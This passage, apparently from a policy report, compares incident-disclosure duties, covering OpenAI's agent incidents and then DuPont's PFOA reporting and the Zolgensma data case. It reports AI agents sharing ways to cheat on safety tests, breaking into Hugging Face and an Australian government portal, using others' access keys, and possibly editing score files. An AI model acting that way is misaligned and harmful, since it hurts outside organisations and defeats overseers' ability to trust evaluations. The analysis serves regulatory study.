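The wiki is a weaker case. The agents were sharing ways to cheat, which suggests they were trying to mislead OpenAI about their results, and OpenAI does not seem to have designed the tests to provoke this. But the agents had permission to use the web, and writing tips on a neglected site does not obviously make a catastrophe more likely. The best argument for a report is that agents were coordinating to defeat the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its models are safe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He campaigns for broader laws, so the gap helps his case, but the wording of the definition supports his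 reading.

If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from either incident, it may also have needed to include the assessment in its next quarterly summary to California. Those summaries are confidential too.

### The two incidents under the EU Code

The Hugging Face break-in fits the EU's Code of Practice much better than California's definition of a reportable incident. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured or deceived, and it requires an initial report within five days. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its report was due by 25 July.

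OpenAI could rely on the Act's narrower list of serious incidents or on its exclusion for research. The research argument fits the model that did most of the work, a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was not just a research prototype.

The wiki incident is harder to classify under the Code. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into the categories of security breach or serious harm. Somebody may have had to clean up the site, but that would hardly count as serious harm to property. The Code's rules on near misses could still have required OpenAI to update its model report if the activity undermined OpenAI's reasons for considering a model safe.

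OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived. If it arrived before Reuters published its story, OpenAI had told a regulator while keeping the incident from the public, which the Code allows because its reports go to officials. If it arrived afterwards, OpenAI may have reported only because it had been found out. Sending a report does not prove that OpenAI thought it had to, since the Code says a report is not an admission.

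Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Outsiders can't tell without knowing when OpenAI answered the EU, but his question shows how a binding rule can get an answer that a letter from two members of Congress could not.

### The Medicare breach under Australian law

Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report certain breaches of data they hold. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes how the law applies to Services Australia, which has 30 days to assess a possible breach and may then have to notify the people affected and the national privacy regulator. The scheme protects personal information, and nobody found evidence that the agent had reached any, so even Services Australia probably had nothing to report. OpenAI had no duty under the scheme because it did not hold the data.

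The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 similarly places the duty to report cyber incidents on the organisation responsible for an asset. The Act would therefore not have required OpenAI to report that its agent had broken into the statistics portal, whether or not the portal would count as critical infrastructure.

A duty of this kind works poorly when the victim doesn't know about the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email. The agency has also been slow to process breaches it does know about. According to IDM's report on a national audit, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

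Officials had meanwhile discussed giving the agency more power over third parties. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a proposal to make them quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. This suggests no such general duty existed. The proposal would not have helped here, because the agent is not known to have taken any identifiers.

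A briefing for the responsible minister said on 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later told parliament they could decide for themselves whether to notify. Australia has criminal laws against computer intrusion, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, a view no court has tested. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

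### OpenAI's reasons and the records behind them

OpenAI explained why it had handled the Hugging Face and wiki incidents differently in a post on 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. For Hugging Face, where its models had affected the security of other organisations, the company said it had "followed a traditional security incident response playbook". It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be discussed in publications such as the safety reports for new models, and had treated the wiki incident the same way because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

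The explanation for the Hugging Face incident has the best support. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May 2026 or earlier, mentions a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, and the company's conduct in July fits such a plan. It contacted the victim within a day of spotting the activity and published the day after that. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in it.

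To explain its silence about the wiki, OpenAI pointed to three earlier publications, including its safety report on GPT-5.6, which it said had described early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. Outsiders can compare those publications with the wiki, but they can't tell from them whether anyone at OpenAI made that comparison when it decided to stay silent. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not released a record of that decision, so on the public evidence its explanation is a post-hoc justification.

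The reason is also fairly weak on its merits. When a known problem recurs across thousands of messages, earlier fixes may have failed. By late July, the obvious comparison was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents had also used an improvised message board before attacking an outside company. Stan argues that OpenAI had been publishing categories of risk while withholding particular instances. The wiki's owner would have learned nothing from a general statement that models sometimes misuse the internet, and an official would not have learned how many agents were involved.

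OpenAI's other reason was that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. This is partly true, since neither California's definition nor the EU Code clearly covers the wiki. But OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff analyse whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". Calling the wiki misalignment should therefore not have settled whether to report it. If staff followed the plan, they may well have left a dated record of what they thought at the time. If they didn't, the lack of an industry standard is a poor excuse for not following the company's plan.

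In the Medicare incident, OpenAI first attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon also told the hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said that because the situation was new, the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

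OpenAI clearly did some checking, because the email of 10 September listed what the agent had done and what OpenAI had found no evidence of. OpenAI was also searching billions of test and training runs, which helps explain why it took until August to find the breach. Neither point explains why a first warning took another 29 days. The claim that the situation was new is hard to accept, because seven weeks earlier OpenAI had told Hugging Face about a much larger break-in within a day or so, even though its facts were far from complete.

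A simpler explanation for how OpenAI sent the notice may be that its security team handled the intrusion by OpenAI's own agent as a routine discovery of a flaw in someone else's product. The Australian email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox meant for such reports. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers security flaws the company finds in other people's products, lets it inform official cybersecurity bodies in certain circumstances but doesn't require it to.

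Kwon opened with an apology and said "Our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, and that it would now notify them immediately and send regular updates. He treated the delay as a mistake, whereas the company's statement on the wiki had defended its original decision.

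### The disclosure framework

On 16 September, eleven days after its statement on the wiki, OpenAI published the framework it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on previously undisclosed behaviour. In one case, a model had searched for other people's access keys and used them without permission. In another, agents had put files on the public internet although their task required them to use only local files. OpenAI cautioned that the reports don't show how often such things happen.

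Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three publication tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable.

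The cases most likely to matter to a regulator therefore get the loosest deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, although the company disclosed it within a day of identifying its own role. The Medicare incident would probably have gone on the same track, so the framework might not have produced an earlier announcement. Kwon's later promise to notify affected parties immediately does more to address that problem.

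The framework is voluntary and lets OpenAI judge which cases matter. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. This partly supports the claim that OpenAI's silence about the wiki incident followed an existing habit. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

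### What the investigations concluded

No American investigator is known to have published conclusions about OpenAI's disclosures by early December 2026. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident, and 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence. California's attorney general was reportedly investigating as well. Investigators could obtain OpenAI's internal records from July and August, which would test its explanations better than further public statements would.

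Australia moved faster. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review of the Medicare breach, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within set times. The government also plans a new AI regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

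OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the Medicare breach, which Albanese called minor. OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, and by then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Companies that report on time under the planned rules should receive some protection from penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet decided how many days companies will get to report.

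## Chemicals: DuPont and the duty to report studies that show substantial risk

American chemical companies have had to report dangerous test results since 1 January 1977, even when nobody has been harmed. The duty is in section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces the duty to a concern that manufacturers were slow to disclose dangers, such as new evidence that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers. In 2004 EPA used section 8(e) against DuPont, which had gone almost twenty years without reporting one finding about a chemical used to make Teflon.

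### How a study triggers the duty

Under the section of the U.S. Code that creates the duty, a company must "immediately inform" the head of EPA when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The section doesn't explain these phrases, so EPA interpreted them in guidance that it issued in 1978 and revised in 2003. EPA acknowledges in its question-and-answer page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, that the guidance, unlike the duty itself, is not binding, so a company can dispute EPA's reading.

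In the revised guidance, EPA (2003) judges whether a risk is substantial by how serious and how likely the effect is. For the most serious effects, including cancer, birth defects and death, EPA gives little weight to likelihood and treats the chemical's presence in commerce as enough evidence of exposure. A company must report soil or water contamination only if significant exposure has occurred or is likely. It can't weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. EPA also sets some numerical limits, so a company doesn't have to report contamination at or below a level EPA presumes to be safe.

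"Reasonably supports" is a low standard. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion. If an animal study shows a statistically significant rise in tumours, the company should consider reporting it immediately, without first assessing all the other evidence on whether the chemical causes cancer. Preliminary results from an unfinished study can qualify too. Serious effects from a chemical still in research and development can also qualify, even if the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

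EPA considers a company to have the information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it has it. EPA also includes information that a prudent person in the same position would be expected to have, so a company can't avoid the duty by leaving a laboratory report unread. Those employees have a personal duty to report, unless the company has set up a procedure for passing findings up to management. Under that procedure, the company must tell the employee in writing whether it reported the finding and, if it didn't, that the employee has a right to go to EPA. These notices create a dated record of each decision, although the guidance doesn't require the company to write down its reasons.

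The statute requires companies to report "immediately" but gives no number of days. EPA first interpreted this as 15 working days, then extended it to 30 calendar days in 2003, partly because companies wanted more time. In an emergency such as a dangerous spill, the company should telephone as soon as it knows. In other cases the 30 days start when the company obtains the information, so a company that takes two months to decide whether a risk is substantial will already be late.

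### When the regulator already knows

A company need not report if it has "actual knowledge" that EPA "has been adequately informed of such information". A company that only assumes officials have heard must still report. The words "such information" also suggest that EPA must have the finding itself, or something very close to it, not just a general awareness of the problem.

EPA has added a related exception for results that corroborate a well-established harmful effect. It defines "corroborate" as substantially duplicating or confirming what is already known, based on factors such as the dose, the species and sex of the animals, how the chemical entered the body, and how soon and how severely the effect appeared. A second rat study that found the same tumours at the same dose would probably qualify. If the tumours appeared at a tenth of the dose, that would be new information and the company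 should report it.

Companies also don't have to report information they obtained entirely from scientific journals or the American news media. Industry groups asked EPA to exempt anything companies had reported to any federal, state or local authority. EPA agreed only in part, because a report to a state might not reach EPA in time. A company that has told one part of government therefore still has to check whether the right officials know.

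### What DuPont withheld

DuPont had used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) since 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In a memo explaining its settlement with the company, EPA (2005) says PFOA stays in the human body for years and is associated with developmental effects in animals.

EPA learned of the first unreported findings from a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who had obtained DuPont's documents in a lawsuit over contaminated drinking water. EPA filed complaints against DuPont in July and December 2004 that together alleged four violations. DuPont then sent EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA had already received most of the contents, but it found three unreported studies among them.

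| Finding | When DuPont had it | When EPA received it |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA had passed from pregnant workers to their babies | June 1981 | March 2001, from Bilott |
| PFOA was in tap water near the plant | 1980s, with more results in 1991 | March 2001, from Bilott |
| Twelve local residents had raised PFOA levels in their blood | By 5 August 2004 | 15 September 2004, from Bilott |
| Ten more residents had raised levels | Samples date from 2002 | 20 December 2004, from DuPont |
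| Three studies of rats that inhaled related chemicals | July and August 1997 | December 2004, from DuPont |

The 1981 finding was the most important because EPA had data showing that PFOA crossed the placenta in laboratory animals, but none from humans. In May 1997, EPA asked DuPont under the plant's hazardous-waste permit for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 data. EPA charged this as a separate violation of waste law. A company's honest belief that a result is too minor to volunteer is a poor reason to omit it when an official has asked for everything the company knows.

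EPA alleged that in June 1991 DuPont set a limit of one part per billion for PFOA in drinking water, and later that month began reviewing samples going back to 1984 to decide whether to report them. One sample contained 3.9 parts per billion. DuPont decided that it did not need to report the results. The company replied that its limit was provisional until February 1992, and denied that the results supported any conclusion of substantial risk. If EPA's account is right, DuPont considered at the time whether to report the water data, so the omission was not an oversight, and the company did not simply invent its position for the lawsuit.

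### DuPont's explanations

DuPont argued that it had already submitted similar results from animals, and that the 1981 human results were "merely confirmatory and not conclusive of substantial risk". Whether the results were conclusive is irrelevant, because section 8(e) has never required conclusive evidence.

The first half is a version of the "regulator already knew" defence. DuPont could fairly say that a chemical's passage into a fetus is not itself an injury, and that EPA already had reason to expect the chemical to cross. But a result in humans doesn't substantially duplicate a result in rats. DuPont itself maintained in its pleadings that humans were not susceptible to one process by which PFOA damages animals' livers. If effects in animals may not carry over to people, evidence of what happens in people is new information.

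In its summary of DuPont's argument, EPA mentions no record from 1981 of anyone at the company calling the data confirmatory. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether this was DuPont's view at the time or an argument its lawyers developed two decades later. OpenAI's statement that the German wiki incident was "similar" to cases it had shared has the same weakness, and applying EPA's test would mean checking how closely the earlier cases matched it.

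After the settlement, a DuPont spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). That explanation is more plausible for the water data than for the placental data, because EPA had suspended part of its guidance on contamination in 1991.

DuPont could also have invoked a five-year time limit on civil penalties. EPA maintained that the violation continued each day the company failed to report. The agency expected to win on this point but acknowledged that a judge might limit the penalty to roughly the last five years. Without EPA's continuing-violation theory, a company that hid a finding for twenty years would be safer from penalties than one that hid it for four.

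### The settlement

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on two projects. It would spend $5 million on research into whether nine of its products broke down into PFOA, and $1.25 million on safer chemistry teaching in local schools. ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA* quotes the company as saying it settled "without any admission of liability".

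The penalty was the largest EPA had ever obtained in an administrative case, and more than ten times its previous record under section 8(e). But it was less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data alone, which EPA calculated as $183.8 million by applying the highest daily rate for nearly twenty years.

EPA accepted much less because a court might have awarded only a small fraction of that amount. Its penalty policy reserves the full daily rate for silence that "directly disrupted" the agency's ability to deal with a risk, and no judge had awarded that rate under section 8(e). If the judge had found no direct disruption, the policy would have divided the $183.8 million by 30, leaving about $6.1 million. Limiting the penalty to the previous five years would, on its own, have left $16.6 million. With both reductions, DuPont would have owed roughly $550,000 for the 1981 data.

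The direct-disruption test lets a company argue about materiality a second time. After losing the argument that a finding was too minor to report, it can still claim that officials would have done nothing differently if they had received it. Officials can't easily prove otherwise, because they never had the chance to act.

EPA reported that companies submitted significantly more substantial-risk reports after the agency filed the first complaint, and that they also sent more information voluntarily. The agency gave no figures, and it was defending its settlement at the time. Still, the increase suggests that other companies had been holding findings they could have reported, or at least deciding doubtful cases in their own favour.

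### The 1991 Compliance Audit Program

EPA already had evidence of under-reporting. In February 1991, after reviewing recent enforcement cases, it said that some companies were wrongly using "weight-of-the-evidence" assessments to discount serious findings, weighing a worrying study against everything else they knew about the chemical. It also warned companies against discounting results on the grounds that the mother animals in a birth-defect study had themselves been poisoned, or that nobody was exposed to a chemical still in development.

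Some companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of section 8(e), making them liable for old studies they had not expected to report. They also said the penalties were so high that they discouraged companies from searching their files. EPA denied changing its interpretation but responded to the complaint about penalties with a one-time amnesty.

A company that joined the Compliance Audit Program agreed to search its files and submit every reportable study. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. EPA would then seek no further penalty because those studies were reported late. The first version of the agreement treated each submission as a violation, but in April 1991 EPA changed it so that companies neither admitted nor denied a violation. If a company left out a study because it decided the study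 was not reportable, EPA could still pursue the full penalty.

Several companies paid the $1 million maximum, according to EPA. At the agreed rates, each must have submitted at least 67 studies if all involved humans, or 167 if none did, so these companies alone had held hundreds of studies in their files. Some of the studies may not have needed reporting, because a company that had reached the cap could add more at no cost and would run a risk by leaving them out. Even so, EPA received information it might never have found through individual enforcement cases.

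DuPont joined the programme in July 1991 and settled in October 1996, but it did not hand over the placental data from 1981. Submitting that data as a human study would have cost at most $15,000. The amnesty relied on each company to judge what was reportable, so it could not reveal a finding that a company had decided, rightly or wrongly, to leave out.

The amnesty also gave DuPont its best defence on the water data. Companies thinking of joining had asked what contamination they had to report, and EPA found its guidance unclear enough to suspend two parts of it on 20 June 1991, six days before DuPont allegedly began reviewing the water samples. EPA said that the statutory duty continued and told companies to make "a reasonable judgement" in the meantime. It planned a second phase of the audit for contamination data but dropped that phase in 1996. In an agreement with DuPont that June, EPA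 promised not to seek section 8(e) penalties over contamination information that predated its revised guidance, which it did not publish until June 2003.

DuPont argued that the promise covered all its water data from before 2003. EPA replied that it had meant to forgive old omissions and had never excused companies from reporting new results between 1991 and 1996. The judge refused to dismiss the charge, but wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense of" the agreement. EPA then limited its calculation for the water data to 1992–1996, which reduced the potential penalty to about $1 million.

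EPA's 1996 promise can't have been DuPont's reason for staying silent in 1991. The promise could still work as a legal defence, because that defence depends on what EPA agreed to forgive rather than on what DuPont believed. The suspended guidance is more relevant to DuPont's state of mind, since the company had to decide whether to report what it knew about the water while EPA was admitting that its instructions needed work.

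### The parallel with AI tests

An AI regulator might want to treat evaluation results much as section 8(e) treats chemical studies. If section 8(e) applied to models, a developer that found strong evidence that an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon would have 30 days to report it, and could not wait for an injury, a release or a finished investigation. Refusals and filters resemble the precautions that keep people from being exposed to a chemical, and EPA gives exposure little weight when the possible harm is grave enough. By the same reasoning, the developer would have to report what the model could do with its safeguards off.

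AI developers' excuses would be similar. A developer that dismisses a break-in on a mock network because the network was too simple is making its own weight-of-the-evidence assessment. EPA answered that the company should report the result and let officials help decide what it means.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. Toxicologists use established test methods and can say whether a rise in tumours is statistically significant. When DuPont agreed to fund new research, EPA could require the laboratories to follow its Good Laboratory Practice rules, and one of the two methods was a published international guideline. AI developers have no methods as settled as these. OpenAI, for example, relied on proxies for autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. A duty to report whatever "reasonably supports" a conclusion of danger would therefore produce more disputes about AI than about rat studies. EPA's trouble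 with contamination, where it suspended its guidance and took twelve years to replace it, may better indicate what an AI regulator should expect.

Models also change in ways that chemicals don't. PFOA was the same substance in 2001 as in 1981, so the placental data was still useful when EPA finally saw it. A developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or replace it within months, and by then an old result may be of little use in judging the current system. This makes 30 days a long time to wait. It also makes the corroboration exception harder to apply, because a test of a new model seldom duplicates a test of the last one. Unlike a chemical, a model might also tamper with its own test by editing the file that holds its score.

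An AI regulator would also have to keep more of what it receives secret from attackers. Under the Act, EPA can generally release health and safety studies even if the company has marked them confidential, and residents near Washington Works would have found the water results useful. With more kept secret, fewer outsiders could check whether an AI company had reported, and it was an outsider who discovered that DuPont had not.

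## Medicines: the Zolgensma data problem and findings short of statistical significance

A company testing a new drug on people in the United States must report dangerous findings while the trial is still running. The reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to every doctor giving the drug to patients in a trial. The rule, section 312.32 of the federal drug regulations, covers laboratory results as well as harm to patients. It doesn't mention falsified data, which was the problem with the gene therapy Zolgensma. The FDA approved Zolgensma in May 2019 while its maker was investigating whether two executives had altered test records.

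### Reporting during a drug trial

The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires the company sponsoring a trial of an investigational new drug (IND) to report any suspected reaction to the drug that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the trial documents don't list it, or list only a milder form.

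A reaction is "suspected" if there is some evidence that the drug caused it. One case can be enough. For example, certain liver injuries are generally rare but are a well-known effect of drugs, so a sponsor that sees one in a trial must report it. If the disease itself often causes the same harm, the sponsor has to compare how often the harm occurs with and without the drug.

Sponsors must also report animal or laboratory findings, including those from other people's research, that "suggest a significant risk in humans exposed to the drug", such as evidence that it causes cancer. According to the rule, such a finding would ordinarily lead to a safety-related change in the trial, for example in the consent form. Outsiders can therefore check a claim that a finding was minor, since a sponsor that rewrote its consent form because of a rat study evidently thought the study mattered. AI regulators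 could use the same check. For example, Anthropic switched off live internet access in its tests after the visa applications, which suggests that it took the behaviour seriously.

Most reports are due within 15 calendar days after the sponsor "determines" that the information qualifies. If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has 7 calendar days from when it first receives the information. If a hospital told a sponsor on 1 March that a patient had died, and the sponsor concluded on 20 March that its drug may have been responsible, the report would have been due on 8 March. If the reaction had instead caused a lasting disability without ever endangering the patient's life, the sponsor would have had until 4 April.

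The 15 days used to run from receipt as well. FDA changed this in its 2010 rule, *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which it said was meant to produce "relevant and useful" safety information. The agency's summary page, *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports*, still gives the old starting point. The new starting point probably spares officials many reports of events unrelated to the drug, but it also lets a slow sponsor postpone its own deadline.

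To limit this, the rule requires sponsors to promptly review and investigate all safety information, and to send relevant follow-up information as soon as they have it. A report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. Sponsors are therefore expected to report first and continue investigating.

### What happened with Zolgensma

Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. More than 90% of untreated children with the most severe form die or need permanent ventilation by age two. The biotechnology company AveXis developed the drug, and the Swiss drug maker Novartis bought AveXis in May 2018.

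Between March 2017 and June 2018, AveXis tested the strength of its batches on mice bred to have the disease. Untreated mice died after about 15 days, so staff could judge a batch by how much longer the treated mice lived. In March 2019 an employee alleged that two senior executives had altered these records or told others to do so. The allegation mainly concerned the dates on which mice had died. AveXis (2019), in a letter to FDA that August, gave the following dates, all in 2019:

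| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Senior management at AveXis learns of the allegation |
| 26 March | AveXis interviews the employee |
| 28 March | AveXis tells Novartis |
| 3 May | AveXis puts the two executives on leave |
| 8 May | AveXis opens a formal quality investigation, having found the allegation credible |
| 24 May | FDA approves Zolgensma |
| 27 June | AveXis completes an interim investigation report |
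| 28 June | AveXis tells FDA |

FDA therefore heard 106 days after AveXis management did, and 35 days after approving the drug.

Mezher (2019), in *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma*, describes an internal memo by Wilson Bryan, who headed the FDA office responsible for gene therapies. Bryan thought that if FDA had known about the manipulation, it would still have approved Zolgensma eventually, but not by the target date of 31 May. He called the mouse test "critical" for comparing the version of the drug used in the first human trial with a later version.

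That first trial was crucial to the application. According to BioPharma Dive, all 15 infants in it were alive and off permanent ventilation at two years, which almost never happens without treatment. Bryan had other grounds for thinking the results applied to the later version, because both versions delivered the same gene in the same way. He also saw no evidence that anyone had manipulated patient data.

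### Whether the company could wait for its investigation

AveXis gave several reasons for investigating before it told FDA. It said the two accused executives were still at the company and could have interfered with the evidence, so it hired outside lawyers and kept the inquiry secret from the two men. Both denied the allegation and, according to AveXis, failed to cooperate. Investigators spent more than 2,000 hours comparing handwritten and electronic records of individual mice. AveXis wrote that its technical experts found no effect on patient safety or on the drug's quality or effectiveness at any stage, and that it had followed standard industry practice. Mezher reports that Novartis's chief executive, Vasant Narasimhan, told investors that the company had not delayed because of the pending approval.

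These reasons justify a short delay. On 14 March AveXis had one allegation and could not reach the employee who had made it. Two weeks later it had interviewed the employee, checked the records and decided the matter deserved further investigation. A cautious company might have called FDA then, though AveXis could fairly have wanted more evidence before accusing two of its leaders.

By 8 May that argument no longer held. AveXis had found the allegation credible, and FDA would not approve the drug for another 16 days. The need for secrecy had also largely passed, because the executives had been on leave since 3 May without access to data, systems or staff.

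AveXis was still investigating when it told FDA about the problem. It relied on an interim report, and wrote in August that the formal investigation was still open. Since the company could evidently notify FDA before the investigation ended, it needed a reason for waiting until 28 June. The only reason it gave was that the interim report had come out the day before.

The finding that patients were safe was a better reason, and FDA broadly agreed with it. But FDA was also deciding whether the evidence supported approval, and Bryan's memo shows that the altered data mattered to that decision. AveXis's experts could have been right about safety even if the company was withholding information FDA needed.

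FDA inspected the San Diego laboratory in July and August. FDA (2019) noted that AveXis had opened its formal investigation on 15 May, after a two-month wait that the investigation file did not explain. Three weeks after the inspection, AveXis said that opening a formal file earlier would have alerted the executives. On the public evidence this is a post-hoc justification, but the dates support it, since AveXis began the formal investigation five days after sending the executives home. The explanation is a weaker reason for not telling FDA, because a confidential call to the agency need not have alerted anyone at the laboratory.

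The inspectors also found that AveXis staff had already noticed errors in the survival records for one batch in August 2018. Most were off by a single day, which the company attributed to unclear instructions, but four were off by between 2 and 19 days. The inspectors found no record that anyone had looked for the cause of those four. AveXis applied for approval less than six weeks after noticing the errors. The errors may not have been part of the alleged manipulation, and inspectors' findings are not FDA's final view. Still, under a rule that counted what a company should have known, AveXis might have been treated as knowing about the problem from 2018.

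It is less clear which deadline AveXis missed. Section 312.32 covers signs of danger to people, and false records of a drug's strength don't necessarily suggest danger. FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* said the law requires truthful, complete and accurate data in applications, but it mentioned no time limit for correcting errors. *Questions Pile up for Novartis as Senators Call on FDA* (Brennan, 2019) reported that five Democratic senators asked FDA whether it would bring back a rule on falsified data that it had withdrawn.

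If the deadlines for trials had covered the altered records, the seven-day deadline, counted from receipt, would have expired on 21 March, long before the approval. The fifteen-day deadline runs from the company's own determination. If that came on 8 May, the deadline would have expired on 23 May, the day before the approval. If AveXis had taken two more days to make its determination, it could have met the fifteen-day deadline and still told FDA after the approval.

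AveXis later promised to notify FDA within five business days after its quality staff received "any credible allegation" about data in a submitted application. The company would still decide which allegations were credible. But even if the allegation became credible only on 8 May, AveXis would have had to report it by 15 May under this promise.

### FDA's reply and the outcome

FDA announced the problem on 6 August 2019. It kept Zolgensma on the market, saying the evidence as a whole still showed the benefits outweighed the risks. It also pointed out that AveXis had known about the manipulation before the approval, and warned of possible civil or criminal penalties. European regulators moved the drug from an accelerated assessment to a standard one. AveXis dismissed the two executives a week after the announcement.

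FDA closed the case on 31 March 2020 without taking regulatory action. Brennan's (2020) *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action* explains that the agency classified the inspection as "Voluntary Action Indicated", meaning that inspectors had found objectionable conditions that fell below the threshold for action. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis* suggests three possible influences on the decision: the promise to report faster, Novartis's tighter control of AveXis, and the finding that the manipulation had not affected product quality. In its public explanation, FDA didn't say whether waiting for the investigation had been a good reason to delay reporting.

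Brennan warned that other companies might now expect to withhold such a problem until after approval without being held responsible. The worry is reasonable, because Novartis got approval earlier than it would have if FDA had known, for a drug priced at $2.1 million a patient. In FDA's defence, the drug worked, and some infants might have died if approval had come later. That is a good argument for leaving Zolgensma on the market, but a weaker one against a fine, which would not have taken the drug away from anyone.

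### Findings that might be chance

AveXis could settle its question by checking old records. Drug companies more often have a few reports of harm and can't yet tell whether the drug caused it. Scientists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and a few reports seldom meet that standard.

Matrixx Initiatives, which made the cold remedy Zicam, argued that the standard should also determine what it had to tell investors. Some people had reported losing their sense of smell after using Zicam's nasal products. Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule* says those products brought in 70% of the company's product revenue. Shareholders sued, saying their shares had lost value once the suspected link became public. Matrixx answered that the reports couldn't be material unless they were statistically significant.

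The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in March 2011. As Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Rules That a Drug's Adverse Event Reports May Be* (2011) explains, the justices held that the shareholders' claims, if true, were enough to show that the undisclosed reports were material to investors. They didn't decide whether the claims were true.

The Court relied on the test from TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) and Basic v. Levinson (1988). Mondaq's *US Supreme Court in Matrixx No Bright Line for Materiality* explains that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Materiality depends on the source, content and context of the information, so three reports from specialists who had examined their patients might matter more than thirty anonymous complaints.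 Companies don't have to disclose every report of harm, and statistical significance remains relevant, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

### Probability and magnitude

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with a different kind of uncertainty. Basic agreed to merge with another company, Combustion Engineering, in December 1978 after two years of meetings. Before that, Basic had publicly denied that it was negotiating. The Court had to decide when merger talks that may fail are important enough to be material.

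It adopted a formula from the 1968 appeals court decision SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur. The formula, in a passage reproduced in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, balances the "indicated probability that the event will occur" against its "anticipated magnitude". For a merger, board resolutions and actual negotiations are evidence that a deal is likely.

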